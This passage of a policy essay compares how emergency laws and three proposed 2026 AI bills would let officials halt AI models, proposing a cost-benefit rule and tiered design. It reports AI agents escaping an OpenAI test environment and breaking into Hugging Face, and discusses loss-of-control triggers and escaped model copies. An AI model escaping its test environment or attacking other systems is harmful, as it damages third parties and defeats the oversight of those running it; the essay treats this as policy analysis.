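| National Emergencies Act and IEEPA | No list, but IEEPA requires a largely foreign threat | "Unusual and extraordinary" under IEEPA | The president, every year | About fifty in force in 2025 |
| Pennsylvania before 2021 | Any disaster | Few | The governor, every 90 days | Over three and a half years for opioids |
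| Pennsylvania since 2021 | Any disaster | Few | The legislature, after 21 days | The opioid emergency ended |

The range of harms an emergency law covers is a poor guide to how much officials use it. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has one of the longest lists of harms, but ministers have never used its emergency powers. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a threat to the whole nation, yet some governments have relied on it for decades.

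Who controls renewal seems to matter more. Emergencies have often lasted for years when the person who declared them could also extend them, as presidents, Pennsylvania's governor and WHO's director-general could. An expiry date gives little protection in such cases. The Federal Reserve is a partial exception, since its board can extend its own programmes but has usually closed them to new borrowers within two or three years. Its power covers only lending, and companies have less reason to borrow from it once a panic is over.

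These cases can't prove that outside approval causes restraint, because there are only a few of them and they differ in many ways. A legislature that already distrusts emergency powers may both write strict safeguards and punish ministers who declare emergencies, so its distrust could explain more of the restraint than the safeguards do. The figures for how often the powers were used aren't comparable either, since one set of British regulations could suspend Acts of Parliament, while one IEEPA emergency might only freeze the bank accounts of a few foreign officials.

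Pennsylvania provides better evidence because the same state changed one rule and kept most of the others. But its governor was a Democrat and Republicans controlled the legislature, as they did in Michigan. A legislature run by the governor's own party might have extended the opioid emergency every time he asked. Several other states limited their governors' powers after the pandemic, so researchers could compare how long emergencies last there and in states that changed nothing. They could also check whether the limits still work when one party controls both branches.

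## How proposed AI emergency powers set their triggers

Three American proposals from 2026 would let a government stop an AI model in an emergency. They agree almost completely on what counts as a catastrophe but differ on who decides to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act alone to suspend a model. Under Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge. A report for California's governor proposes letting state officials order an immediate halt, subject to later court review. California's officials could also act over a serious risk of losing human control, without showing that a catastrophe was imminent.

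None of the three proposals had become law by December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first. Anthropic's text is an early, private draft that competes with several others, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). From 7 December, California's legislators can introduce bills based on the report, according to CalMatters.

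| | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft | California report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | The same figures | A catastrophic threat, presumably as in SB 53, or a serious risk of losing control |
| Routes to harm | Several kinds of weapon, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, escape from control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control | Presumably as in SB 53, but loss of control is enough by itself |
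| Evidence | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | Enough to persuade a judge | "Compelling evidence" |
| Who orders the halt | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington | State officials |
| When a court gets involved | After a final order | Before any order | After the order takes effect |

The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion come from California's SB 53. Anthropic's list of routes to catastrophe is the shortest. Press accounts of it mention only biological weapons, while the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons.

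### The case for each proposal

The FRONTIER Act's main attraction is speed. A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has thirty days to decide. A model could therefore be offline for about six weeks before a judge assessed the evidence. To overturn the final order in court, the developer would have to show that it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is a hard test to meet.

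As drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill also lets the Secretary limit an order to certain users or uses, or suspend a model only until it has particular safeguards. The order must explain how the developer can get it lifted. The Secretary must send it to Congress within three days and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But anyone who breaks an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison. An order also covers modified copies of the model and later models that learned substantially from its outputs.

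Anthropic says its draft bill would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Having a judge decide first protects a company from an official who is mistaken or holds a grudge. Anthropic has reason to care about this protection because, according to CNA, the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June.

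Requiring a judge's approval needn't cause much delay. American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing from the other side. The department would have more difficulty producing evidence it could show a judge, because early in an incident it might have only a worrying tip.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that a company the law would regulate helped set its thresholds. This is a weak objection to the figures, since the FRONTIER Act uses the same ones, but a stronger one to the requirement to go to court, which makes the power harder to use against Anthropic.

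California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has changed his mind about emergency shutdowns. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to turn off the models they control. He worried that it would stifle innovation and that it exempted smaller models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026). In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies, he asked a panel of experts how a shutdown might work. The resulting recommendations, which he unveiled on 18 November, also include a power to limit the use of AI to design more advanced AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

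Under California's proposal, the developer would be expected to act first. State officials would step in only if there were a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the company couldn't or wouldn't deal with it, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Companies would have to plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable autonomous agents and cut off access, and independent experts would test those plans regularly. UA.News adds that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and then investigate what had gone wrong. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order.

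California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Anthropic also welcomed the report, but in the statement CalMatters quotes, it praised the proposals for independent evaluation and didn't mention the shutdown power.

The federal proposals would affect California's. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but not for emergency shutdowns. On a plain reading, California could keep a power to shut models down but lose the reports and audits it would use to decide when to do so. Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas. In June the company wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so it presumably thinks its own draft is strong enough.

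President Trump could veto any of these proposals. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the new Congress, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a shutdown power, about forty House Republicans and eleven Senate Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin thinks there may be enough support in both parties for kill switches and mandatory incident reports, though he is less sure of this than of support for tighter security.

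### The Hugging Face breach

An incident from July 2026 shows how differently the proposals could work. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then began to contain them.

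The FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report the incident, because it treats any loss of control over a frontier model as a "critical safety incident", even if no one is harmed. A developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so OpenAI's deadline would have been about 23 July, ten days after the attack ended.

California's current law might not have required developers to report the recent hackings. San Jose Inside's *Newsom Changes Mind on AI, Orders CA Agencies to Develop Safety Plans* describes the law's reporting threshold as high and says that advocates of tighter rules want the law to cover such incidents. Newsom asked his experts how to include them. The November report would also shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft requires developers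 to report critical safety incidents, but it borrows some of its language from California. If it also borrowed the existing definition of an incident, it might not cover incidents like the hackings either.

Nobody outside the test knew whose agents had carried out the attack until a week after it ended, so a shutdown order could only have prevented another attack.

The Commerce Secretary would have had a fair case for an order under the FRONTIER Act. The agents had already carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, one of the routes to harm listed in the bill. The Secretary would have had to argue that the same agents might next cause a billion dollars of damage or injure more than fifty people, perhaps by breaking into a hospital network. The bill covers a developer's internal use of a model, so it wouldn't have mattered that OpenAI was only testing the agents. A sensible order might have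 banned further tests in which the agents could reach the internet and left everything else running.

Anthropic's draft would have made this harder, because the department would have struggled to convince a judge that a billion-dollar loss was imminent once OpenAI had started to contain the agents. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the incidents so far has caused damage on that scale. A judge would probably take that into account, though it wouldn't settle the matter because the draft concerns future risk.

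California's officials would have met the legal test most easily, since the agents had plainly escaped human control. But they would probably have had no reason to use the power, because OpenAI was already acting.

Including loss of control is therefore the most important way any of the three proposals broadens its trigger, and it is unrelated to wages or mental health. It lets officials act before anyone can estimate how much damage a model might do. It could also cover many trivial escapes, such as an agent opening a web page it was supposed to leave alone. Its scope would depend largely on how the legislature defined "serious risk".

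### When export controls stopped two models

The US government had already halted access to AI models without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, one of its most capable models. LawAI, Bullock's institute, calls the decision unprecedented and says officials were worried about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

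Anthropic said that the restrictions halted access to two of its models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The interruption lasted nineteen days, less than half the maximum length of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act.

Export-control law concerns who may receive a technology, so the government didn't have to define catastrophe or estimate how many people might die. The main statute also exempts most decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. Because the restriction was based on nationality, it was badly suited to the problem. An order under the FRONTIER Act could have limited the model's help with hacking and left American hospitals and accountants free to use it for everything else.

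The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent a repeat. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could go to court to block any other restriction based substantially on such a risk. Anthropic's draft likewise bars every other department and official from suspending a model.

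An official could still try to get around the FRONTIER Act's ban by giving a different reason. The government might say it wanted to keep a valuable technology from a rival country and argue that catastrophic risk had little to do with the decision. A court would then have to determine the real reason. Officials got around several older emergency laws in much the same way.

One case can't show how often this would happen, but it does show that a legislature doesn't rule out shutdowns by writing a very narrow trigger or none at all. Officials may instead use a law that doesn't define catastrophe.

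### A rule for deciding when to act at once

A simple calculation helps to show what a good trigger would ask about. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the harm will happen.
- *L* is the total loss if it does.
- *r* is the share of that loss that only immediate action would prevent.
- *C* is the cost of acting.

If officials wait, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If they act at once, it falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*), but they also pay *C*, whether or not the threat turns out to be real. Anything that ordinary measures could prevent later makes no difference to the choice, because officials can still take those measures in either case. So acting at once is better when

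*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *L* × *r* gives the lowest probability at which immediate action is worthwhile, *C* / (*L* × *r*).

Suppose that suspending a widely used model would cost its users and developer $2 billion, and that the feared disaster would cost $100 billion. If suspending it now would prevent half the loss, officials should do so once the probability of disaster is above 4%. If it would prevent only 1% of the loss, it would save at most $1 billion, so officials shouldn't suspend the model even if the disaster is certain. The table gives the threshold for other cases, all with a $2 billion cost.

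| Share that only immediate action prevents | Loss of $10 billion | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | Never | 20% | 2% |
| 2% | Never | Only if certain | 10% |
| 1% | Never | Never | 20% |

Most slow harms have a low *r* because a legislature has time to prevent or repair much of the damage by ordinary means. For example, a 45-day suspension covers about 2.5% of the five years over which workers lose the $300 billion in wages. If the suspended model accounts for a tenth of the job losses, the suspension saves about $740 million in wages, well short of the $2 billion it costs. Employers who switched to a rival model would reduce the saving further.

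A slow harm could still justify an emergency order if it were large enough. In the very unlikely case that a single model caused all the job losses and employers had no substitute for it, the same suspension would save about $7.4 billion, and the rule would favour it at any probability above about 27%. A distant harm can also have a high *r*, as in the earlier case of a government about to hand its army over to AI systems permanently.

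So *r* is a better test of whether a danger is an emergency than how soon the harm would occur. A statute that requires "imminent" harm only approximates that test, because an attack can be imminent when switching off the model would no longer help.

A billion dollars of damage meets the American legal definition, but under this rule, suspending a model at a cost of $2 billion to prevent that damage would never be worthwhile. A narrower order could be justified at a much lower cost. If officials could block detailed laboratory questions from unverified users for $20 million, and this would prevent half of a billion-dollar loss, the order would be worthwhile once the probability of that loss exceeded 4%, the same threshold as before. The power to restrict part of a model's use may therefore matter more than the power to shut it down.

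Under the FRONTIER Act, benefits count only in routine safety assessments, where independent verifiers must judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The Secretary's test for an emergency order covers neither the model's benefits nor whether the order would prevent much of the harm. California's requirement to use the least restrictive measure comes closer to accounting for the downsides of intervening.

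### What the rule leaves out

To apply the rule, officials have to put a dollar value on fifty deaths. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $14 million, so preventing fifty would be worth about $700 million. On those figures, officials shouldn't pay $2 billion to prevent fifty deaths, even if those deaths were otherwise certain. Many people would reject that conclusion, and a legislature might prefer to set a number of deaths above which cost matters much less.

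The calculation also leaves out whose rights an order infringes. It might justify reading everyone's chatbot conversations if that were the cheapest way to prevent an attack, because a small loss of privacy for each person is hard to price and easy to set at nearly nothing. Rights work better as limits on what officials may do than as costs in the calculation.

The risk of irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen, is a reason to act sooner than the rule recommends, because the Secretary can lift a suspension a week later. But some suspensions also do permanent damage, for instance if a small developer goes bankrupt, so irreversibility doesn't always favour action.

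The most serious omission is that officials will rarely know *p*, the probability of an attack. If experts put it somewhere between 1% and 20%, officials can't tell whether it exceeds a 4% threshold. Suspending a model briefly can give them time to find out whether the threat is real. If the cost builds up evenly, a three-day suspension costs about $130 million, compared with $2 billion for 45 days. That may be a reasonable price, as long as officials can extend the order if the threat is real.

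*C* should also include any harm that a false alarm does to later warnings. Evidence on the size of that harm is mixed, so any particular figure is hard to justify.

### Where to put the breadth

The rule helps explain when a broader definition would change what officials can do. Adding lost wages to a definition raises the *L* that the law recognises but does not change the other three quantities. If a statute also requires officials to show that an order would prevent much of the harm at a reasonable cost, the broader definition will seldom lead to a shutdown over lost wages.

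A legislature could avoid relying on a closed list of harms by adding a general clause that covers any harm of the same severity "that an immediate order would substantially reduce". CSIS found that all the American bills cover certain weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, and that most also cover loss of control. The general clause would add hospital deaths from a dosing error and usually exclude lost wages, but it would give officials more room to argue about which harms qualify. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), on which the company based its draft bill, keeps a list but says it may need to change as AI develops. It would then matter a great deal whether Congress or an agency could change the list.

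Drafters must also choose whether emergency powers apply when there are signs of a particular harm or as soon as a model has a dangerous capability. The FRONTIER Act requires a risk of harm and covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The amount of computation is easy to check, but it becomes a worse measure of danger as developers learn to train capable models with less of it. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10²⁵, would exempt developers below a certain revenue or research budget, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. This partly answers Newsom's 2024 objection that small models can also be dangerous.

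Capability triggers can give earlier warning, since a test can show that a model can help make a pathogen before anyone has tried. They are less suitable for deciding on a shutdown, because many people may use a capable model safely and several companies may reach the same capability within months. The government would then have to stop all of them or explain why it chose one.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, use a capability threshold more cautiously. They are concerned about AI systems that automate AI research, and want the government to specify in advance when this would pose severe risks. If a company crossed that line, the government's response would be much milder than a shutdown. It would encourage the company to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure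 that even this would do more good than harm, partly because governments might implement it badly.

Legislators must also decide whether several small incidents can count as one large one. If copies of the same agent carried out forty break-ins in a month, each causing $50 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the American threshold. A law could add up incidents that involve the same model and the same fault within, say, ninety days. That would cover the break-ins and perhaps a series of suicides linked to one chatbot, but not job losses spread over many models and thousands of employers. If the law added up every harm from AI, it would be hard to tell which model to stop.

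The standard of evidence is easy to confuse with the probability of harm. California's standard, "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat, could mean evidence that a catastrophe is likely, or strong evidence that there is a 5% chance of one. A laboratory test might well provide the second kind. If courts required the first, officials could never act on a small chance of an enormous disaster, even though the expected harm would sometimes justify it.

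Longer orders can reasonably require stronger evidence. A tip from a company's engineer might justify a three-day order, and a written technical assessment might justify a 45-day order. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach with its provisional and final orders, but it lets the Secretary renew a final order repeatedly. Emergencies have lasted a long time when officials could renew their own declarations, so it would be safer to let Congress or a court decide on a second renewal.

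### A tiered design

These choices suggest a law with several levels. The government would monitor a broad range of harms, and would have to show more at each level before it could interfere with a model.

| Level | What officials must show | What they may do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Signs of any serious harm linked to AI, or any real loss of control | Require incident reports, publish figures, commission studies | Auditors and the legislature |
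| Correct | An identifiable model is contributing to serious harm | Order tests or repairs after a short hearing | The ordinary courts |
| Restrict | An order now would prevent much more than one after a hearing | Limit certain users or functions for up to 14 days | A judge within three days |
| Shut down | The harm is severe and no narrower restriction would be enough | Suspend the model for up to 45 days | A judge within three days, and the legislature for any extension |

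Job losses would stay at the first level unless something very unusual happened, and lawmakers would use the figures when writing ordinary tax and benefit laws. Suicides linked to one chatbot would reach the second level, and perhaps the third if the developer refused to change it. The Hugging Face breach would have led to an immediate report and then an order to repair the test environment. Officials could have imposed a restriction if OpenAI had kept running the tests. If hospitals were still using the model that miscalculated doses, officials could act within hours to block its use for prescribing. They could shut down the model used in the pathogen attack only if someone else might soon use it in the same way and blocking biological questions wouldn't work.

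In an emergency, officials would need to be able to go straight to the highest level. A rule that made them try each milder step first would be dangerous in an attack that lasted two days.

The proposals already include parts of this. The FRONTIER Act requires reports of escapes that cause no harm and allows partial restrictions, and California's report starts with the developer's own containment plan. According to CalMatters, the report leaves out discrimination, job loss and harm to children's mental health, but its coauthors think auditors who learn to test for catastrophic risk will find it easier to test for other harms. This would gradually broaden what governments monitor without broadening what they can shut down. China's levels, by contrast, depend on severity, and a shutdown wouldn't help with every severe incident.

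The proposals mostly lack a reliable way to escalate a case. Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports go to the Under Secretary, who has no duty to pass them on to the Secretary. Independent verifiers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years need to hire one. If a smaller company reported an alarming escape by an AI model, nobody would be obliged to consider an emergency order. A law could fix this by requiring a written decision within a day of any report that mentions a continuing danger to life.

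The most obvious weakness of a tiered law is that everything above the second level depends on *r*, which officials would have to estimate quickly from poor evidence. An official who wanted to shut down a model could insist that only immediate action would help, and a judge with three days to study secret technical evidence might well defer to the official.

Slow harms could also stay at the first level indefinitely. A government might publish careful figures on lost work for ten years and treat this as its response. One remedy would be a deadline. If a measure of harm passed an agreed threshold, the legislature would have to vote on a proposal within six months, though it could still reject it.

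Companies would have a reason to understate incidents, since a report could lead to a restriction. Heavy fines help only if someone can discover the understatement, and auditors depend on the companies for access and often for payment. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The November report suggests that the state might assign auditors to developers instead of letting the developers choose.

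Some models would be out of an emergency order's reach wherever the trigger was set. California's experts acknowledge that a model is hard to disable once copies are running on independent servers. If a developer has let anyone download a model, an order to that developer may prevent almost none of the harm, however severe the harm is and however clearly the law defines it. An order would have been useful only before the release.
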